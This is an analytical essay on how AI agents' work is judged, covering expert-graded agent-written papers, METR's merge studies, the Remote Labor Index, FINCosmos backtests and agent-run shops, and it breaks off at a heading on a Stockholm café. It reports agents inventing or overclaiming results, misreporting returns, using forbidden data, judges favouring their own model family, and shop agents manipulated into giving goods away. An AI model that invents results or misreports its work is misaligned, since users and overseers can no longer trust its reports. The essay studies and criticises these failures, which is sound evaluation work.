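OpenClaw had a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The team's fix restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its project files. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of the context it had built up each time. Without the fix, the agents would probably not have finished. But an agent that keeps losing context is more likely to forget its instructions, so the bug may have caused some of the instruction drift. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because the TabPFN run had far more of them but was no different in quality. That comparison is weak, since the two runs had different questions and different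 graders.

The team also gave both agents another 24 hours after they had submitted their drafts, reviewed them as "Weak Reject", and listed what they would do with more time. The Personas agent spent nine hours of the extension testing a new method, which failed. The extra day did not rescue either paper, though it probably didn't make either one worse.

Finally, the team found the writing impenetrable and asked for a more readable version. The graders still complained about the prose, but their main objections were to the data and the reasoning, which a rewrite couldn't fix.

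The team meant all of these interventions to help the agents, so, except for the restarts, they make the rejections more convincing. An acceptance would have been harder to interpret, particularly because a person had noticed that the drafts were unreadable and sent them back, which the agents should have done themselves.

### What twelve collaborators expected

Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators to predict them. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Two people said 10% or less, and one said 95%.

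Their predictions about what would happen along the way are more informative. Eleven people answered this part.

| Event | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 | No. The agents resolved every obstacle except the OpenClaw bug |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 | The team found none |
| Obvious formatting errors | 7 | Yes, both papers were too long |
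| Invented results | 6 | Only by subagents, and the main agent caught them |
| Misreporting an experiment | 4 | The team found none in the final papers |
| A catastrophic action | 2 | The team reported none |

The collaborators were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Their predictions about research judgment were more accurate. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

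They also gave a median 60% chance that the agents would clear a more moderate bar. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a newsletter that summarised the study, says both medians "held up", which is generous. Kirgis and colleagues treat the moderate bar as met because the agents produced minor findings that interested the graders, but the survey required a novel and defensible answer to the research question, or one that impressed the reviewer. Africa's interest in one side result might barely qualify, but the TabPFN paper does not seem to.

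Two rejections can't confirm the 30% figure either. An agent with a 30% chance of acceptance on each paper would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would do so 25% of the time. The grades alone are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. The claim that these agents were far from succeeding depends on the reviews and the logs, which the team spent over a hundred hours analysing.

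### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

Eight of the twelve collaborators had said that if the agents failed, a better scaffold might make the difference, and three more were sure it would. Similarly, a reader commented under the essay that budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The reader says ChatGPT helped draft the comment.

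Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, the company's scaffold, using the "Ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the agent resumed work, until it ran out of time or money.

This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The paper again reported a negative result from experiments that were too small, and it had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It improved on the first attempt by using a dataset with a real distribution shift.

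The team says the repeat reproduced nearly all of the failure modes, but the budget failures were only loosely similar. The first agent stopped with most of its money left, and the second ran out of money with most of its time left. The loop that restarted the agent made it almost impossible to stop with most of the money unspent, so the reader's comment looks right on this point. The repeat also changed both the model and the scaffold, so it is impossible to tell which caused any difference.

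The poor research choices persisted after the change, which is the more important finding. However, Kirgis and colleagues report no expert grade for this paper, so readers have only the team's own assessment.

### Graders with an answer of their own

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in their own way. This could have affected their reviews. In a side comment in his published review, for example, Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which the agent had never seen. He said he would leave this comment out of a real review.

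The brief for the Personas run also required the agent to work with weights and described the main alternative, activation steering, as flawed. Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights. The agent compared the two methods and found that working with weights had no advantage when both had the same capacity. Africa's first criticism was that this result made the purpose of working with weights unclear. But the brief had required it. A reviewer who hadn't helped to pose the question might have given the agent more credit for a result that went against the brief.

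Nguyen already knew from experience that the agent's internal signals do not work, so he learned little when the agent confirmed it, though another specialist might have learned more.

I doubt that any of this reversed a verdict.

Any competent reviewer could see that six failed signals don't justify a claim of impossibility, and that a measure is flawed if it rewards a model for repeating its training vocabulary. Bias would matter much more for a borderline paper, where one point on the scale decides the outcome.

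The graders were also coauthors of the study. Stephan Rabanser belongs to both the team that ran it and the group behind the TabPFN paper, and Africa and his colleague Konstantinos Voudouris were among the twelve forecasters. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and the rejections fit that view. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and invite other experts to judge the agents' papers. For now, outsiders can do so only for Personas, because the team withheld the logs and agent-written paper for TabPFN, which received the harsher grade and had the only repeat.

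### Creativity, judgment or lock-in

The coauthors disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", which means sticking to an early conclusion whatever the later evidence. The survey results don't resolve this disagreement because the team combined creativity and judgment in one category, which covered seven of the twelve predictions about why agents would fail.

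Whether an agent is locked in or lacks ideas affects how quickly the problem might go away. A locked-in agent might recover if someone cleared its memory and restarted it, but an agent without ideas would not. The agents' early hypotheses were good, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not the main problem. The agents could also have handed the problem to subagents with a clean memory, but they rarely did. One test would be to give a fresh agent the failed results and the negative reviews and ask it for a new plan. If experts liked the plan, that would point to lock-in.

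The design may also have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, so an agent that reached a dead end was likely to write a paper about it.

### Criteria written in advance

Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-up studies on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and want the core team to include people who disagree with them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

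Lee and colleagues point out that the graders in the shadow evaluation judged the papers only after they were written. Writing the conditions first stops graders from changing the standard after they see the work, and it lets the agents know what the standard is. But GPT-6 Astra graded the papers instead of the scientists, using checklists that another AI model had drafted and the scientists had edited.

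The finding that no paper passed needs careful interpretation, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. The judge faulted 128 papers for inadequate files or records, but only 83 for missing the scientific targets. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and ranked first. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a reviewer, was more lenient towards models from its own family. If GPT-6 Astra has the same bias, the ranking is doubtful, but leniency can't explain why its own papers all failed.

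Some of the results support the shadow evaluation. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that agents failed to backtrack properly in 34 and checked their own work too leniently in 58. Longer runs by a given agent did not produce better papers, which fits Kirgis and colleagues' view that more time would not have helped.

The two studies had different findings on honesty, even though both tested Claude Opus 4.8. In the larger study, all 15 of the model's papers failed the integrity check, nine of them for claiming work that the agent had not done. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their final papers. They had told the main agent to double-check its subagents, which may have helped. They were also looking for deception in support of an attractive result, whereas the integrity check covers any mismatch between a paper and its code. Running the same integrity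 check on the Personas paper could test these explanations.

### Papers that only AI has reviewed

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and let the agent choose its own question. GPT-6.1 Sol, working on a laptop, had 12 hours to produce a draft and two more to respond to a review. Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. AI reviewers from two other model families then judged all five final papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference.

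Fujimura reports all five runs, so readers have no reason to suspect that rejected papers were left out. Four were pre-registered. The other was a pilot that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three of the later results, as the paper discloses. Fujimura used 13 earlier runs to develop the instructions.

The verdict on quality is much less certain. The outside reviewers read only the papers, and Fujimura cites research by Luo and colleagues showing that problems such as leaked data are far easier to detect from code and logs. The shadow evaluation also gives reason to distrust a favourable AI review. The Stanford tool recommended accepting early drafts from the same runs whose final papers the experts graded 1 and 2, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The stricter AI reviewers rejected the drafts, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge having no good paper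 to test those reviewers on, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

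## Code patches and commissioned work judged by whether the recipient would accept them

When a programmer sends a patch to a project's maintainers or a freelancer sends a finished job to a client, the recipient decides whether to accept it. Several evaluations imitate that decision by showing agents' work to someone in the recipient's position and asking whether they would accept it.

### Working code that a project could not use

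METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, ran a small study of this kind in 2025 and published it that August as *Research Update*. Its staff tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as an agent in a basic scaffold, on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen tasks came from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python library Hypothesis. The projects' own maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours.

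METR first scored the patches by running the original human programmer's tests, which the agent could not see. A staff member then read the patches and judged whether the project could merge them, meaning add them to the official code, without substantial extra work.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR picked one run per task at random and reviewed 15 of these runs by hand. None of the 15 patches was ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests.

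| Defect | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these five defects. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch ready to merge, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time a maintainer needed to do the whole task.

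One task was to write a function that splits text without breaking an emoji in half. METR judged the agent's version functionally identical to the human one, but it was longer, did not use the library's existing counting function, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

The result for patches that passed the tests is based on only four patches. If half of all such patches were ready to merge, a random sample of four would still include none that were ready about 6% of the time. The reviewers were METR staff who knew that an agent had written every patch. They did not review any human patches in the same way, so it is unclear how many patches by experienced programmers would have met their standard.

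The instructions may explain some of the defects. METR told the agent to run the project's formatting checks and to include the code it had used for testing, but never explicitly asked it to document the new feature. A regular contributor would know that the project expects documentation. Whether an agent should work this out from the surrounding code depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. METR says that better prompts might close part of the gap.

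### What the maintainers decided

METR (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. This time the reviewers were four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

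The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not who or what had written each one.

METR acknowledges that this blinding was only partial. AI-written code has recognisable patterns, and a maintainer might remember a human patch already in the project. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. This instruction favoured the agents, since missing tests were the only defect shared by all four passing patches in the earlier study.

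The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches. METR reports that the agents' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test pass rate. When METR divided the merge rate by 0.68 to allow for the human result, the gap shrank to 24.2 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or roughly 39% of those that passed. The rate varied by model, and LeadDev, a trade publication, puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds.

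### Why the human patches matter

Maintainers rejected about 61% of working agent patches, but they also rejected 32% of human patches that their own projects had accepted. Part of any rejection rate therefore comes from the reviewers, whose tastes differ, as those of the NeurIPS committees did, and whose standards change over the years. Without the human patches for comparison, a reader would blame the agents for all the rejections.

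Most of the rejected human patches were close to acceptable. Maintainers rated about 85% of all the human patches as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable change, so many of the rejections must have been over minor details. When METR repeated its analysis using this looser standard instead of the merge decision, the agents still scored about half as well as the tests implied. The maintainers' strictness about details therefore can't explain the gap.

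Dividing the agents' rate by the human rate puts the agents at about 58% of the human level. METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would still not be merged after this adjustment therefore slightly understates the agents' average performance. The adjustment is also imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the agents at 49% to 72% of it. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

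The 68% also doesn't measure how often a person's first attempt would succeed. A human contributor usually submits a patch, gets comments and revises it, and the version in the project's history is the result of those revisions. The agents had one attempt and no comments, so METR says that its comparison of AI with humans is not on equal terms and that the rejections do not prove a limit on what the agents can do. A fairer comparison would use the first drafts of human patches, or let the agents respond to the maintainers' objections.

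METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 tasks on which patches had failed and found only one where a valid patch had failed. OpenAI's audit, published a month earlier, found far more faulty tests, but it covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing. If METR missed some faulty tests in its small check, both the pass rates and the merge rates are too low.

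Some patches were rejected for style or for breaking project conventions, but others did not fix the reported bug or broke other code, and the tests had missed these faults. The difference ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, it is unclear whether the larger difference reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

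Estimates of how long a task an agent can handle depend heavily on who or what judges the work. METR estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the patch. METR warns that these estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. It found only weak evidence that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the test score, and that evidence mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

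The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the merge rates are out of date for current agents. The maintainers also knew they would not have to maintain any code they approved.

### Freelance jobs and the reasonable client

A patch changes a few lines of an existing project, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole commissions, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a piece of music. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built the index and released it in October 2025.

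Its 240 projects come mainly from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The team advertised for freelancers in 43 categories of work and bought samples of their past work for $41 each on average. It added a few commissioned pieces and, with the creators' permission, some work it found online. Each project consists of the brief, any files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole collection was worth about $144,000.

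The index excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a group or waiting to see whether the work succeeds. It also excludes content writing, because AI systems could already do much of it. It therefore doesn't measure the share of all freelance work that agents could take over.

Graders compared the agent's work with the professional's. They passed it if they judged that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfied the brief at least as well as the professional's version. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Three graders judged each piece, with a limit of 20 minutes, and the majority decided.

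The best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on five, and GPT-5 on four. Many of the failures were obvious. Almost 18% of the submissions had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when almost every project fails. Two graders who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

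The team's other checks are more informative. Its members re-examined every piece the graders had passed. Two of them also regraded 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no acceptable work among the rejections. However, a sample of 50 is consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the winning score. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves, because faults will be harder to spot.

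The graders also knew which version came from the AI, and their training covered common AI mistakes. A grader who looks for garbled text in an image is more likely to find it. This hardly matters for work as bad as the early submissions, but it could change a close decision.

The index also has no human baseline like METR's 68%. The professional's work is the standard, so it passes by definition, and nobody hired a second freelancer to do the same job and graded the result the same way. Three graders might well decide that a second designer's logo falls short of the first designer's, even if the client would have been happy with either. Mazeika and colleagues told graders to forgive small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's had similar ones, which helps. A competent freelancer would probably still score below 100%, but nobody has measured this.

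### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Agents have improved quickly on the index since then. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of the projects, its Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder both give 16.1% for Fable 5. The lower figure is probably right, because 38 of the 240 projects is 15.8% and no whole number of projects gives 16.1%.

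The agents also had a much better set-up in 2026. In the first round, a submission cost $2.34 on average, and one of the scaffolds stopped by default after an hour. In the second, each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out, which was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety made these changes so that a poor set-up would not hide what the models could do. The sixfold rise therefore combines the effects of better models and better set-ups.

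The update includes three of Fable 5's pieces as examples: a ring design, an advertisement and a set of architectural drawings. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for the job. They failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a recording, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't convert the scores into a task length, although METR does this for code.

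### When a model replaces the professional grader

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI with professionals, and models did much better on it. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) describes GDPval's results as near parity with humans, at a time when no agent could complete even 3% of the Index's own projects. These findings can both be true because GDPval concentrates on tasks that many occupations share, such as writing, web research and administration, while the Remote Labor Index includes many animation, architecture and audio projects. Whether AI "can do professional work" therefore depends heavily on which tasks are tested.

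The professionals who grade GDPval don't know whether a person or a model produced the work, which is an advantage over the Remote Labor Index. But professional grading takes a lot of skilled labour, and GDPval-AA avoids this by using an AI grader.

OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI called the grader "not a full substitute" for the experts. The gap may be different for the grader in GDPval-AA.

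An automated judge that rarely disagrees with human graders can still get an agent's pass rate badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on four older agents matched the human graders' 3.3%. On newer agents, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

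When acceptable work is rare, wrong approvals can greatly inflate the score. Suppose a judge approves every acceptable piece by GPT-5.5 but also approves one in eight of the unacceptable ones. It would agree with the human graders on 88% of the projects and still report almost three times the true score. On a test where about half the work is acceptable, wrong approvals and wrong rejections have more chance to cancel out.

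One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a judge can miss a fault. The brief asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. AI judges are still poor at operating such programs, so they tend to miss the same things that AI workers get wrong.

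The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, which suggests that GDPval-AA is useful for comparing models. Professionals still need to judge the work to determine how much of it they would accept.

### Satisfied users with wrong results

The human judges so far could see most of what was wrong with the work, but an investor reading a financial report often can't. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), released in November, was designed to measure how often an agent satisfies a user with a wrong result.

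In each session, a simulated user wants to test an investment strategy. The strategy has six parts, including which shares to pick and when to sell, but the user starts with one vague idea and reveals the details only when the agent asks. The agent has to find its own price data, then run a backtest, a calculation of how the strategy would have performed in the past. The agent may not use data from after a certain date, and it has up to six turns of five minutes each.

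Four agents and one model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times, for a total of 150 sessions. The user was satisfied in 35 of them. Programs and an AI judge then applied 15 pass-or-fail checks, and all 35 of those sessions failed at least one check that a program ran.

Two very strict checks, an audit of the delivered files and a test of whether the process record is complete, guarantee that result. Of the 120 sessions with a proper agent, 119 failed the audit and all 120 failed the completeness test. Because every session failed the completeness test, it can't separate good work from bad, and it would have produced a rate of 100% whatever else the agents did.

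Cao and colleagues report what happens without these two checks, and it changes little. Two of the 35 sessions would then pass, both by OpenAI's Codex, and even in those two the reported returns do not match the ones that a program calculated from the files. The other 33 failed for more serious reasons:

- In 29 sessions, the agent did not supply the list of trades or the prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns.
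- In 15, it used data from after the permitted date or made trades before the signal that was supposed to trigger them.
- In 15, it tested a different strategy from the one the user wanted.

These faults overlap. A result with no list of trades can't be checked but might still be right, while either of the other two faults makes a result wrong. Each of those two faults affected 15 of the satisfied users, so between 15 and 30 of them received a wrong result, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The evidence supports that range better than it supports a count of 35 out of 35.

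In one session with Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, the user was satisfied with work that contained such errors. The user wanted to buy shares that had recently fallen, hoping for a rebound, but the agent ranked shares by how much they had risen. Its report also gave the worst loss along the way as 18.96%. According to the agent's own data, the loss was 21.91%, past the 20% limit at which the user wanted to sell.

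### How far to trust a simulated investor

Claude Opus 4.8 played every user in these sessions, so no person was pleased or misled. Cao and colleagues cite research which found that no language model faithfully reproduces the decisions of individual investors. A real client might be harder to please, or might stop reading after the first page.

The simulated user also seems to have been more lenient than its instructions allowed. It was supposed to end a session as satisfied only if the reported returns could be traced to trade dates and prices, yet in 29 of the 35 cases the agent had not supplied the trades or the prices. Some of the gap between satisfaction and correctness may come from the simulated user not following its instructions. People also approve work they haven't checked, but this experiment can't show how often.

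Two financial experts reviewed 60 of the failed sessions and attributed 53 of the failures to the agent, three to the simulated user and four to the grading. The experts had not helped build the test, but they were paid members of the team, so their review was not independent. The five-minute limit also complicates the results, because it cut off 70% of the agents' turns, and an agent short of time may well leave out the list of trades.

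### Passing, pleasing and being correct

User satisfaction gave some indication of quality. Before the pass-or-fail checks, sessions with satisfied users scored 50.8 out of 100 for quality, compared with 21.0 for the agents' other sessions. Users could tell a serious attempt from a hopeless one, but they could not tell whether the numbers were right.

METR's maintainers had the opposite difficulty. They could read every line, and they rejected working code because it was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. They had good reason, since they would normally have to maintain the code for years. The emoji function was correct and passed its tests, but the project could not have used it as it stood, whereas the investor was pleased with a backtest that was wrong.

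Tests are limited in a different way, since they check only what their writer thought of. This is why some patches passed without fixing the bug. The program checks in FINCosmos have the same limit. They can confirm that the reported returns follow from the list of trades but, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, they can't prove that every figure in the list is real.

Changing the judge can also change the ranking. Google's Gemini CLI and Codex tied for first among the four agents by user satisfaction, each satisfying users in ten of 30 sessions. When an AI judge applied the checks assigned to it to those sessions, it approved eight of Codex's and none of Gemini CLI's. Across all four agents, it approved 17 of the 35 sessions that had satisfied users, although two financial experts had found that its grades agreed with theirs about as closely as they agreed with each other. The AI judge assessed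 the contents of the reports well, but the remaining faults were found only when a program recalculated the results.

The checks were strict, but an agent could pass them with practice. Cao and colleagues let a version of Claude Code repeat each task, with its scores after every session and a memory that carried over. It eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions. It learned to hand over the list of trades with prices, which suggests that many of the original agents could have done so if they had known someone would check. On six of the ten tasks, the last requirement it met was to give every rule in the strategy one exact meaning, so defining what the user wanted was apparently harder than supplying the evidence.

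## Shops run by an agent with real customers, staff and money

A shop's cash balance shows whether customers paid more for the goods than the goods cost. As a measure of the agent running the shop, it turned out to be harder to interpret than it looks, although it seems to make judges unnecessary. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models on real-world jobs, had an agent run a shop from a fridge in Anthropic's office in 2025. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each run by an agent.

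### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the first shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack, and could also search the web and keep notes.

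Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and charged the business an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. Although the customers and their money were real, the suppliers were not, so the month provides little evidence of how the agent would have coped with a supplier that overcharged or delivered late.

The shop lost money, and the steepest fall came from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent bought a lot of cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also:

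- told customers for a time to pay into an account that it had made up
- passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online
- charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free
- gave out numerous discount codes, and some goods for nothing

Anthropic said it would not hire the agent, but blamed many of the errors on poor tools and instructions. That explanation is plausible for the loss on the cubes, which better cost information might have prevented, but less convincing for the discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

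On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know why this happened. The test's design may have contributed, because the agent had some false information about its situation, including that it was using email when it was using Slack.

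### Better tools, a manager and more machines

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (December 2025) describes a much better-equipped business. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

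Anthropic also added two agents. One designed and sold merchandise, which mostly went well. The other, named Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

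One of the changes that helped most was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of this phase. The chart behind that claim combines machines in San Francisco, New York and London, so one machine's profits could mask another's losses. Anthropic does not say whether the figures deduct the model's fees or the price of a laser etcher that Andon Labs bought. The etcher made tungsten cubes much easier to sell at a profit.

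Anthropic also kept changing the set-up, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. The employees who were the shop's customers had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which could have increased profits even if the agent was no better at running the shop.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from the middle of this period, covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by Andon Labs' staff. This is compatible with Anthropic's chart if most of the profitable weeks came later. The interventions also make it unclear how much of any profit was due to the staff rather than the agents.

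An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 ran a promotion offering a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, which saved the business.

Another agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each to people who had copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. No order went through, because a human had to approve the final step. These agents would probably have lost far more with sole control of the money, so the balance overstates how well they can run a shop on their own.

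### Reporters as customers

Late in 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* quotes the Journal as reporting that the agent also gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish.

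Outsiders have better evidence for this failure than for most of Project Vend, because the people who reported it had received the free goods themselves. The agent could not withstand a newsroom of customers who were determined to cheat it. Most shops don't face that, so the failure is poor evidence of how the agent would handle ordinary trade. But a business that anyone can message still needs some resistance to manipulation, since one persistent customer may be enough to empty it.

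### A boutique with a three-year lease

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. Its agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease, gave Luna a corporate card, and told it to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit. SFist (2026) reported that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. According to a late-April Bloomberg story reprinted in Accounting Today, the company also obtained the permits and agreed to pay $7,500 a month in rent.

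Luna chose the branding, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by phone and email.

Reporters found the stock puzzling. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. The front windows were empty, and the shop had no sign.

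SFist reported that Luna forgot to schedule any staff for opening day. Shop Association, summarising the New York Times article, says that Luna's scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. A closed shop is good evidence of a management failure because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste in products.

The founders left out price tags because they wanted customers to talk to Luna, so a customer has to pick up a telephone receiver and ask what an item costs. Luna might quote $28 for a mug or $14 for some pistachios. Months later, a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink. The clerk was not allowed to sell it to him, so he had to order it from Luna, which told him that the shop did not sell lollipops.

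Luna seems harder to exploit than Claudius was. Axios reported that Luna refused to give a discount to a visitor who haggled over a $75 hoodie, and would not reveal its profit margins. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a customer who got a free sweatshirt for making a video about the shop, which may have been a sensible trade, and a television reporter who tried to get a candle the same way and failed. But this evidence comes from a few conversations with casual visitors, whereas Anthropic's staff put pressure on Claudius for months.

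### A dismissal with a prompt

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker for the first time. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, much as the App Store agent lost track of its credentials. It had given the worker warnings and arranged extra training but taken no action over the worker's contract.

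Andon Labs then stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

"AI fires human" is a misleading headline because staff at Andon Labs noticed that nothing was happening, chose the moment, pointed Luna to the relevant rule and asked a leading question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also thought that the company had led Luna to the decision. Asking the same question about a punctual worker as well would have tested Luna's judgment better. Without the reminder, the experiment would have measured how long Luna took to act by itself, if it acted at all.

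The worker had also gone to buy snacks on the company card after Luna withdrew its permission. Another time, Luna told the worker to stop because leaving would have left the shop unattended. Few managers would have kept this employee, so the case is a weak test of fairness. Luna's next decision is more revealing, because it quickly recommended a replacement who may have lacked the right experience and had already missed an interview.

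Petersson told one outlet that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He told another that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, which could be bad for people who work under those models. Both may be true, but only the first is about what happened in the shop, where the agent was too slow to fire the worker.

### The café in Stockholm

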